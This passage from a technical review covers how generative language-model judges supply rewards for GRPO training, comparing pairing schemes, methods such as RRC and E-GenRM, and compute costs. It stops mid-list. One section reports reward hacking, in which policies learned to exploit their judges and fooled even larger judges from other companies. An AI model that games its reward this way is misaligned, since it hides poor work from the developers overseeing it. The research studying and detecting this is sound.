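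Verdict accuracy also no longer separates the stronger models well. On HelpSteer3, the large general models that Lai and colleagues tested all scored between 75.9% and 79.9%, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons ranged from 11.7% to 37.9%, excluding Gemini 3 Pro. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better on both measures. A developer choosing between judges should rerun them with the same prompts, with the responses in both orders, and read a sample of the traces behind their right verdicts.

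## Using the trained judge to reward another model

When GRPO trains the policy, it needs a reward for each of the n answers the policy writes to a prompt. A pointwise judge supplies these rewards directly. With a pairwise judge, the developer has to decide which answers to pair and how to turn the verdicts into rewards.

### From judgments to rewards for a group

| Scheme | Judgments for n answers | n = 8 | n = 16 |
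|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | n | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Every answer against one fixed anchor answer | n | 8 | 16 |
| Ring, in which each answer meets the next | n | 8 | 16 |

Presenting each pair in both orders to reduce position bias doubles the numbers in the last three rows. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses both orders when comparing all pairs, and also in a variant that needs only n − 1 pairs. The variant compares one of the policy's own answers, the anchor, with each of the others, and the anchor's reward is its average score over those pairs.

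When a judge scores each response separately, the scores often tie. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gets finer rewards by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4.

With pairs, the rewards depend on which answers meet. Suppose that the policy writes eight answers and that the judge never makes a mistake. If it compares all 28 pairs, the best answer wins seven times, the second-best six times, and so on down to zero. With one anchor whose quality lies between the third- and fourth-best answers, three answers earn 1 and five earn 0. In the ring, the answers might stand in the order 3, 8, 6, 7, 1, 2, 4, 5, where 1 is the best, and the last one meets the first. The sixth-best answer then stands between the two worst and wins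 twice, as often as the best answer does. GRPO turns these wins into the following advantages:

| Answer | All pairs | One anchor | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +1.53 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Second-best | +1.09 | +1.29 | 0 |
| Sixth-best | −0.65 | −0.77 | +1.15 |

In this group, the ring makes the sixth-best answer more probable. Such errors average out over many prompts if the order is random, but they add noise to every update. The anchor never gives a worse answer a higher reward than a better one, but it can't distinguish the best from the second-best. It also gives no signal if it beats every answer in the group or loses to every one.

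If the judge compares the policy's answers only with one another, the reward curve also can't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison produces one win, so the average win rate in a group is always 50%, however good the answers are. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* therefore tracks progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

### The ring in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

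NVIDIA used the ring for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge scores each of the two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and adds a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, starting from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The judge's training reward falls as each of its three scores moves further from the annotators' score, and an unreadable output lowers it by another 10 points.

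Each training step of the policy covers 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing the answers in a ring takes 2,048 judgments, while comparing every pair would take 15,360. An answer's reward is the average of the two helpfulness scores it gets from its two comparisons. This should remove much of the noise in the example above, since a mediocre answer next to two bad ones still gets a mediocre score. The ring also puts each answer first in one comparison and second in the other. If the judge gives every first answer half a point too much, all 16 rewards rise by the same amount, and GRPO removes this increase when it subtracts the group's average.

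When both answers get the same score, the ranking score breaks the tie. If both score 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first answer gets 4 + (3.5 − 2) = 5.5 and the second gets 4 + (2 − 3.5) = 2.5. Two tied answers can therefore end up further apart than two answers the judge scored 5 and 3.

With these rewards alone, the policy's outputs quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, which the judge never sees. NVIDIA added a length term to the reward:

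w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest output in the group has a w of 1 and the longest has a w of 0. The training program subtracts the group's average w from each output's w, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward, once for the reasoning and once for the answer. The shortest output also earns a bonus of 0.5 if its score is in the top fifth of the group. Outputs became 30% less verbose during training, with no loss of accuracy. To control length in SERL, Ou and colleagues instead count only comparisons between answers of similar length and give shorter winners a larger reward.

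NVIDIA does not always compare answers in a ring. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the judge and the length control but compares all pairs of answers to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares every answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and averages the judge's scores on separate criteria. These averages can still differ when every answer in a group loses to Gemma's, whereas a simple win-or-loss reward would be the same for all of them and give no training signal.

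### RRC: rewards from rankings

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual method of turning a generative judge's verdicts into scores wastes the judge's ability. In this method, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer from the current policy, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the verdict that the new answer is better. But after writing out its reasoning, a judge is nearly always close to certain. When Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise judge to write reasoning and then a quality label, 88% of the label probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Rewards this close to 0 or 1 hardly separate two answers that both beat the reference, even if one is much better.

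RRC (ranking-based reward construction) uses only the judge's verdicts and counts how many comparisons each answer wins. One version compares all pairs in the group and rewards each answer with 0.1 times its number of wins. The other compares every answer with several anchors, which are answers that a frozen reference model writes before training starts. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight answers and eight anchors per prompt. In both versions, the judge can vote eight times on each pair.

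Comparing all pairs can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each then has one win, so counting wins doesn't show which is best. A program breaks these cycles by accepting the most one-sided votes first and overruling any later verdict that contradicts them. Without this step, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.6 points lower with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

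The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering. All the reward models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference data. The numbers of judgments are derived from the settings.

| Source of the reward | Judgments per group | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the verdict (baseline) | 8 | 35.8 | 10.5 |
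| Wins over all pairs | 28 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 10.6 |
| Wins over all pairs, eight votes | 224 | 40.0 | 15.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 41.3 | 11.8 |

The policy scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning. Changing from verdict probabilities to wins with voting added up to 5.5 points, more than the 2.6 points from replacing the scalar model with a generative judge. Other benchmarks also improved; for example, Math500 accuracy rose from 41.2% with the baseline to 48.6% with anchors and voting. The order of the four RRC versions is less certain, because each AlpacaEval 2 score has a margin of error of about three points.

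Wang and colleagues present anchors as the version that needs less computing, but for a group of n answers, anchors reduce the number of judgments only when there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 of them, or at most three when n is eight. With eight anchors, the judge made more than twice as many comparisons as with all pairs, yet training took 2.6 hours less. One possible reason is that the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes it, but can't compare a pair until both answers are finished. Judging also ran on its own GPUs, in parallel with the policy's updates. This explains how eight times as many judgments could add only one or two hours, and why training time is a poor measure of how much computing each version used.

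Wang and colleagues tested whether the gains came only from more judgments by giving the baseline as many judgments as RRC, this time with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The baseline scored 32.8% when it took a majority vote and 30.1% when it averaged the probabilities. RRC scored 36.4% when it counted wins over all pairs and 35.8% when it counted wins against anchors, so more judgments alone were evidently not enough. But the baseline compares each answer with one reference answer, while RRC compares each answer with seven or eight opponents. Averaging the verdict probabilities over the same eight anchors would show whether counting wins matters or whether more opponents are enough.

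Adding anchors or votes improved the policy by smaller and smaller amounts. Performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256 anchors, perhaps because that many answers from one model repeat one another. A fixed set of eight anchors could also become too easy as the policy improves, until every answer in a group beats all of them.

### Whether a better judge makes a better policy

The five lower rows of the RRC table use the same kind of judge, yet their policies range from 35.8% to 41.3%, so a judge's accuracy can't determine the policy's quality by itself. Lai and colleagues also found a weak correlation between verdict accuracy and policy quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, tested this relationship in a controlled setting.

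The researchers treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge, whose scores count as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Judges without reasoning learned to output the score alone. Reasoning judges first imitated the gold-standard judge's traces and then trained with GRPO, where the reward fell with the square of the error:

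r = 1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

The researchers then used each judge to reward policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 updates. During training, they had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. These scores show whether a policy is learning the qualities the labels were meant to capture or only how to get high scores from the smaller judge.

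In the table, agreement is 100 when a judge always matches the gold-standard judge and 0 when it matches no more often than chance.

| Judge that rewarded the policy | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Policy's score from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
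| 4B, reasoning imitated first | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated first | 89.3 | kept rising |

Of the five judges, the one with the highest agreement on a fixed test set failed by this measure, so a developer who chose by agreement would have picked a judge that gave the policy misleading rewards. A 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement succeeded. Two 4-billion-parameter judges less than a point apart in agreement had opposite results.

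The policies whose scores fell were reward hacking, meaning they raised their reward without doing the task better. Their reward from the training judge climbed to almost the maximum of 9 while the gold-standard score dropped. A larger judge without reasoning delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but neither it nor a KL penalty prevented the drop.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges also learned to exploit the judge instead of writing better answers, although the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. They checked 100 outputs of one policy by hand and found the exploit throughout. The gold-standard judge had the same weakness, and rewriting its instructions several times to warn it about the exploit didn't help. The exploit also worked on another company's judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's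 outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5.

So the study can't show that reasoning judges produce better policies, only that they produce policies that a stronger judge scores highly. Imitation may explain the difference. A small judge that copies the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably copies its errors too, so the outputs it overrates also get high scores from the gold-standard judge. A judge that learned to reason by itself makes different errors, which the gold-standard judge can catch. The effect of reasoning length fits this explanation. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning traces that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The judge trained on the longest traces agreed most closely with the gold-standard judge and produced the policies with the highest gold-standard scores.

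Pairwise judges followed the same pattern. The reasoning version agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of comparisons, compared with 90.0% for the version without reasoning. The policy trained with the reasoning version again got high scores by exploiting the judge.

Testing a policy with a second language model is a weak safeguard, even when the second model is larger and comes from another company. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families accepted the same wrong answers. The exploiting policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then jumped. A developer who sees such a jump should read a sample of the policy's outputs before continuing training. On tasks with checkable answers, a program can also check whether accuracy has risen along with the reward.

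### Why a fixed judge goes out of date

A judge's measured accuracy applies to answers like those in its training data. Training a policy on the judge's rewards shifts the policy's answers toward ones the judge wrongly scores highly.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge mistakenly rewards. The flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy on a test set. But during training, each flawed answer gets a higher reward than the rest of its group, so GRPO makes the flaw more common. If its share doubles every 50 updates, more than half of all answers have it after 450 updates, and the judge is wrong about most answers even though its weights haven't changed.

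Updating the judge along with the policy would correct this, but it requires labels for the new answers, and people can't supply them at the speed of training. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, get around this with a question whose answer is always known, namely whether a text comes from a set of good reference answers or from the policy. They call the method Reinforced Adversarial Learning. One step works as follows:

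1. The policy reasons about each prompt and writes eight answers.
2. The judge reads each answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer.
3. That probability is the reward, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The judge trains on the same answers, labelled as generated, together with the reference answers.

If the policy finds a trick that fools the judge, answers that use it enter the judge's next batch with the correct label, and the trick stops earning a higher reward. This judge outputs a single letter and writes no trace, so it works more like a scalar model than a generative judge. Training two models against each other would raise similar difficulties if the judge wrote traces.

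The main difficulty is keeping the judge and the policy in balance. If the judge recognizes every generated answer, all of them get rewards near zero, and the small differences that remain give the policy little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore use an **update gate**. They keep a running average of the judge's accuracy at telling the two kinds of answer apart, and skip its update while that average is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for most other tasks. After at most 20 or 50 skipped updates, depending on the task, they train the judge anyway so that it never falls far behind the policy.

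For their hardest task, they also used **averaged weights**. One copy of the judge trains, and a second copy gives the rewards. At each update the reward copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the training copy:

new reward weights = (1 − τ) · old reward weights + τ · training weights

If τ is 0.1, a sudden change in the training copy reaches the reward copy gradually, 65% of it after ten updates, so the judge scoring the policy changes smoothly. On the same task, the judge's batches included some of the policy's older answers so that it would still recognize tricks the policy had used before.

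Bou and colleagues first tested the method on tasks where a program could check the answers, though the method did not use those checks in training. On four-digit multiplication, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for one rewarded directly for correct products. On arithmetic puzzles written as code, the figures were 87.8% and 85.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy needed a 32-billion-parameter judge to reach 87.8% on the puzzles, and reached only 71.8% with a judge its own size. The policies trained with judges also ran for more updates than those trained with direct rewards.

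The hardest task was writing a research grant abstract from only the grant's title. Biomedicine PhDs and PhD students saw a real abstract next to a generated one and mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time (±9 points), up from 44% before training. Five language models made the same mistake 35% of the time. The judge's accuracy on new answers repeatedly fell as the policy learned new ways to fool it, then recovered as the judge learned to detect them.

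In another experiment, Bou and colleagues compared a jointly trained judge with a frozen one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The policy had to write research abstracts, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With Haiku, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With joint training, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical. The judges also differed in how they gave rewards, since Haiku compared pairs and gave a reward of 1 or 0. J-Zero made a closer comparison by using the same judge, either frozen or still training. The frozen judge did worse there too, with progress stalling early.

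Reinforced Adversarial Learning rewards resemblance to the references, so an answer that is better than every reference but reads differently would earn a low reward. The method suits tasks with many excellent examples. A developer whose judge learned from preferences would instead have to periodically collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and continue training the judge on them.

### E-GenRM: a judge behind a shopping assistant

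In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a pairwise judge for the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. They took their labels from customers' behaviour. If a customer asked for a comparison of three products and later bought one, the preferred answer was the one that favoured that product. A language model wrote the rejected answer by changing one thing in the preferred answer, for example by misstating a fact about a product or ignoring the customer's earlier preference. Annotators reviewed 500 of these training examples and approved 94.2%.

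The judge writes weighted criteria, scores both answers on each one, and cites its evidence. A program adds up the weighted scores to find the winner. Training began with supervised learning on 4,492 traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and continued with GRPO on about 2,250 further examples. GRPO rewarded the judge for a correct verdict and, with a smaller weight of 0.25, for claims that GPT-5.6 Sol found the evidence supported. After the first round of GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter judge was 73.2% accurate. Accuracy was 70.2% without the reward for supported claims and 54.2% without the reward for a correct verdict.

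Sun and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter judge on 373 comparisons labelled by experts. Its position-consistent accuracy was 82.6% from the conversation alone and 87.4% when it could also search product information and reviews. The best competitor, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a written list of criteria, scored 80.4% without search. The margin of error for a sample this size is about four points, so the judge's two-point lead without search could be due to chance, and much of its seven-point lead with search comes from the extra information.

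They then used the judge, E-GenRM, to train the assistant. On an internal scale, the assistant scored 0.653 before training, 0.728 after GRPO with E-GenRM, and 0.715 after GRPO with a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that experts had calibrated. Using a general model as the judge therefore gave most of the improvement without training a judge. DPO on pairs ranked by the judges produced lower scores, 0.705 with E-GenRM and 0.686 with Gemini.

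In a 14-day test with Taobao customers, the assistant gave effective help in a larger share of conversations than a control assistant did, by 1.39 percentage points, and user satisfaction was 2.33 points higher. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, were 0.043 and 0.008. After a standard correction for the three measures Sun and colleagues tested, the gain in satisfaction remains significant but the gain in effective help does not. The more satisfied customers had no part in scoring the assistant during training. However, the test can't show whether E-GenRM was a better choice than Gemini, because Sun and colleagues don't describe how they trained the control assistant.

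## What a generative judge costs in computing

A generative judge takes more computation to run than a scalar model because, after reading an answer, it also writes a trace of several hundred or several thousand tokens. During policy training, it does this for every answer the policy produces.

### Computation, waiting time and memory

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Writing T tokens with a model of P parameters therefore takes about 2PT operations. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate. A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 does 1.5 times as much computation as a scalar model of the same size that reads the same 1,000 tokens and writes none. If the judge writes 4,000 tokens, it does five times as much.

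Waiting time grows much faster than computation. A model can read all the tokens of an answer in parallel, but it has to write a trace one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Several traces can share each fetch, so a GPU is efficient only when it generates many at once.

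The judge also takes up memory while it is loaded, even when it isn't scoring anything. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter judge take up 144 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 GPU can hold. Each unfinished trace needs additional memory for intermediate results, which limits how many traces can run in parallel. A model that uses few of its parameters for each token can still need a lot of memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, but all 30 billion have to be in memory.

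Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured computation and time. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Either a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model or Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative judge, then assessed the solutions. The table gives averages per problem. The computation for two judgments is derived from the figure for one.

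| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the scalar model | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
| Judging each one once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Judging each one twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

One round of judging took about 76 times as much computation as scalar scoring. Most of that gap comes from model size, since Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters, and writing the traces accounts for the remaining factor of less than four. The gap in time is far larger, with two rounds taking about 2,000 times as long as scalar scoring.

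In their 2025 paper on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues wrote that the low efficiency of generative judges hinders their large-scale use in online training. They added that voting need not add much delay, because a judge can write around eight judgments in parallel. Montgomery and colleagues' timings support this only when the GPU has spare capacity. Heimdall took 552 seconds for two judgments and 657 seconds for eight, which is 19% longer. But going from 32 judgments to 64 nearly doubled the time, from 1,826 seconds to 3,424. A training step needs thousands of judgments, which already fill the GPUs, so using eight votes instead of one will take nearly eight times as long or require nearly eight times as many GPUs.

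Developers now use generative judges in large training runs despite the computing power these judges need. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the frontier models trained with them.

### Training the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives enough detail to estimate the computing used to train its judges. Supervised training ran on 8 A100 GPUs and took about 10 hours per epoch (one pass over the data), or 80 A100-hours. GRPO ran on 32 A100s and took about 20 hours per 100 steps, or 640 A100-hours. The reasoning judges did best after two or three epochs and 100 to 200 GRPO steps, for a total of 800 to 1,520 A100-hours. The paper gives one set of figures for all its judges, so a small judge may have needed less and a large one more.

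The supervised figure doesn't include the computing used to produce the training data. gpt-oss-120b first had to write a trace and a score for each of about 164,000 answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained on these traces wrote 982 tokens on average. If gpt-oss-120b's traces were about as long, it wrote roughly 160 million tokens. A developer who buys traces from a commercial model would pay for these tokens.

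GRPO took most of the computing but mainly improved the format of the judgments. After supervised training, 5% to 10% of the outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. This also reduces the computing needed to run the judge, because an output that never stops runs to the 4,096-token limit. If one judgment in ten did so and the rest averaged 982 tokens, the judge would write about a third more text.

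DeepSeek-GRM-27B took more compute to train. Its cold start took 19.2 hours on 128 A100s, or about 2,460 A100-hours, and its online training took about 2,000 A100-hours. The cold start used more compute here, probably because it included more than a million general instruction examples.

Using a judge can easily take more compute than training it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policy training used 32 A100s for the policy and another 32 for the judge. A run of up to 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 A100-hours for a single policy, at least two and a half times as many as it took to train the judge.

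### The cost of one training step

A developer can estimate how much a judge will write before starting a run:

tokens per step = prompts × judgments per group × orders × votes × tokens per trace

"Judgments per group" is the number of judgments needed to compare or score all the answers to one prompt. "Orders" is 2 if the judge sees every pair in both orders and 1 otherwise.

In a training step with 512 prompts and 8 answers to each, a pointwise judge scores every answer once, which makes 512 × 8 = 4,096 judgments. A pairwise judge that compares all 28 pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders makes 512 × 28 × 2 = 28,672. J1's traces settled at about 500 tokens, while a judge that reasons at length may write 4,000. The table gives the total for each combination, in millions of tokens.

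| Judging method | 500 tokens, 1 vote | 500 tokens, 8 votes | 4,000 tokens, 1 vote | 4,000 tokens, 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer separately | 2.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 131 |
| All pairs, both orders | 14.3 | 115 | 115 | 918 |

If the policy's answers average 1,000 tokens, the policy writes 4.1 million tokens in this step, and the judge writes between 0.5 and 224 times as many. The highest figure results from comparing all pairs in both orders, which multiplies the judge's total by 7, and from long traces and voting, which each multiply it by 8.

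Eight votes on short traces take as much compute as one long trace. Voting raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by a few points at most, and longer traces help mainly on questions that require reasoning. A developer who has the compute for only one of these methods should therefore test both on held-out comparisons from the intended task.

At two operations per parameter for each token, the step takes between 3.3 × 10¹⁶ and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations with an 8-billion-parameter judge. A 72-billion-parameter judge would need nine times as many.

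One measurement allows a rough check of the formula. The policy training that took about six times as long with a pairwise judge also used groups of eight. For groups of that size, the formula gives 3.5 times as many judgments as with a pointwise judge, or 7 times as many if each pair is judged in both orders.

The formula does not include the text that the judge reads. When each pair is compared in both orders, the judge reads every answer 14 times. With 1,000-token answers, the 28,672 comparisons require reading at least 57 million tokens, four times as many as the judge writes in 500-token traces. Reading then accounts for most of the computation, though not necessarily most of the waiting time.

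Token counts are also an imperfect guide to training time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that generating a token takes less time than training on one, and that some parts of training generate no tokens. In its experiments, a learned critic, which predicts rewards without writing anything, added about a quarter to the training time. The policy's training program never trains on the judge's tokens, so a judge that is the same size as the policy and writes as many tokens should add less to the training time than the policy does.

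### How much of a training step judging takes

Without a generative judge, writing the policy's answers, or rollouts, is usually the slowest part of a training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements in which this took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time. In the paper's own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the policy wrote longer reasoning. When a program checks the answers, scoring takes almost no time. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) in total over the 150 steps of the first training stage.

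A judge can take more time than the policy's rollouts. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) timed a setup with 32 GPUs for training and another 32 for the judge. Early in the run, computing the rewards took 254 of the 390 seconds in an average step, or 65%. Late in the run it took 285 of 510 seconds, or 56%. The judge's share fell because the policy was writing longer answers, which took more time to generate.

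The size of the judge relative to the policy also matters. In a test of *WeChat-YATT* (2025), a training library, the judge was much larger than the policy, and judging was the main bottleneck even with 32 GPUs assigned to it.

*PAIR* (2026) estimates that judging every step an AI agent takes during a task would require about 770,000 judgments and 107 GPU-hours over 500 training steps, or half a GPU-second per judgment. At that rate, each training step in the worked example would need 34 GPU-minutes for 4,096 pointwise judgments or about 4 GPU-hours for 28,672 pairwise ones. The actual time per judgment depends on the size of the judge and the length of its traces, so a developer should time a few hundred judgments before relying on such an estimate.

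GPU-hours also include time when the GPUs do little work, which Zhao and colleagues describe in the two usual arrangements. If the policy and the judge take turns using all the GPUs, most of the capacity goes unused near the end of each turn, when only a few long texts are unfinished. If the judge has its own GPUs, it can score each answer as soon as the policy finishes it, but it has little to do at the start of a step, when few answers are ready. Zhao and colleagues raised throughput to between 1.5 and 2.05 times that of these arrangements by moving GPUs between tasks during the run, which suggests that the usual arrangements waste at least a third of the capacity. Their judge could write up to 20,000 tokens per answer, so a judge with shorter traces might waste less.

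When the judge runs on separate GPUs, as in the RRC experiments, training time alone may not show how much computing the judge uses. A developer comparing two judges should therefore record both the length of the run and the total GPU-hours, including the judge's.

### A 72-billion-parameter judge and an embedding score

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of a large judge with that of a much simpler reward. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about Thai law and cite the relevant sections. All the training runs rewarded correct citations. To score the quality of the answer, one version of the training used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge how fully the answer covered a reference answer and whether it contradicted the reference. The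 other used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and rewarded answers whose numbers were close to those of the reference.

The embedding version took 104 hours to train on one A100 and cost about $85. The judge needed a second A100, and training took 132 hours, for a total of 264 GPU-hours and about $216. Of the 160 additional GPU-hours, 132 came from keeping the judge loaded on the second GPU and 28 from the longer run. The judge fitted on one GPU only because Akarajaradwong and colleagues stored its weights at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, which reduced them from 144 GB to about 36 GB.

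The table gives the average of three scores, for citations, coverage and consistency with the reference answer. The general questions cover corporate and commercial law, as the training data does. The tax questions are harder and come from a different area of law.

| Model | General law, judge | General law, embedding | Tax law, judge | Tax law, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
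| Typhoon2 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 38.9 | 35.6 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 37.8 | 36.6 |

On general law, all three models did better when trained with the embedding score as the reward, which takes less computing than the judge. But the models trained with the judge contradicted the reference answers less often. For Typhoon2, consistency was 90.3% with the judge and 87.6% with the embedding score.

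On tax law, the judge did better for two of the three models. The embedding score had also stopped being useful there, because answers that resembled the reference were no more likely to be complete or consistent with it. But the differences in the tax results are small compared with the variation between repeated tests, so they are weak evidence that the judge was worth the extra $131.

Both rewards depended on a reference answer. A developer who has reference answers can first try an embedding score, which takes less computing than a generative judge, and check on a sample whether it agrees with human ratings. This option is not available for requests without a reference answer.

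### Judging or writing more answers

A developer can also use a judge to pick the best of several finished answers. Instead of running the judge, the developer could use the same computing to generate more answers and take the most common one, a method called majority voting. This works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as with numerical results, so it can't replace a judge for essays.

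Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods at equal computing cost, with one model as both author and judge. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of judgments of each solution, and λ the length of a judgment relative to a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

C = S · (1 + λV)

The trained judges could write judgments twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Generating 16 solutions and judging each one 4 times therefore takes as much computing as generating 16 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 144 solutions, which majority voting could use instead.

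When Singhi and colleagues counted the computing used for judging, the judge needed eight times as much computing as majority voting to match its accuracy. Earlier comparisons had left out that computing and compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions. The judge looks efficient by that measure, because with 32 judgments per solution it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. The table shows how much more computing the judge needed than majority voting, first to match its accuracy and then to achieve the gain in the last column.

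| Model and test | Computing to match | Computing for the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly doubled |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Majority voting made better use of a small compute budget than judging in every case. On MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, judging could still improve results, while generating more solutions could not. Some of the gains are uncertain because the MATH test had only 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is about five problems. The judge helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong.

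A better judge lowers these multiples. A trained judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing that the same model needed when only prompted. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained for long reasoning, had the smallest multiples. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may become worthwhile at lower budgets.

For developers with enough compute to both generate solutions and judge them, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide the compute budget, C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of judgments per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. By this estimate, the best use of ten times the compute is to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often.

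Later in 2025, Montgomery and colleagues responded to this result with a third option that combines majority voting with a scalar model. The scalar model scores every solution, and a program adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, the method was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting and 60.8% for choosing the solution with the highest score. It added only 2% to the computing.

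This combination also beat the generative judge when computing was limited. With as much computing as it takes to write about 16 solutions, its best version led by 2.5 points. The paper's headline figure, a lead of 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes per problem, is less informative because, according to the paper's timings, that is only enough time to write one solution and judge it twice, so the judge had no other solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough time to write and judge four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. The generative judge did better only when each problem had more than about 22.5 minutes on one H100.

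## Ways to cut the cost of judging

The cost of judging depends on how many judgments the judge generates, how long each trace is, how much text the judge reads and how long the rest of the system waits for it. Comparing answers in a ring or against a few anchor answers reduces the number of judgments, and filtering the votes gives more accuracy per vote. Other methods shorten the traces, leave them out, generate them while the policy is busy or store parts of them for reuse.

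### Reasoning at length only when short answers disagree

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, describe E-GRM, a generative reward model that skips its long reasoning on inputs it finds easy. It works as follows:

1. The model writes five short answers in parallel, with different sampling settings.
2. If at least four of the five agree, their answer is final.
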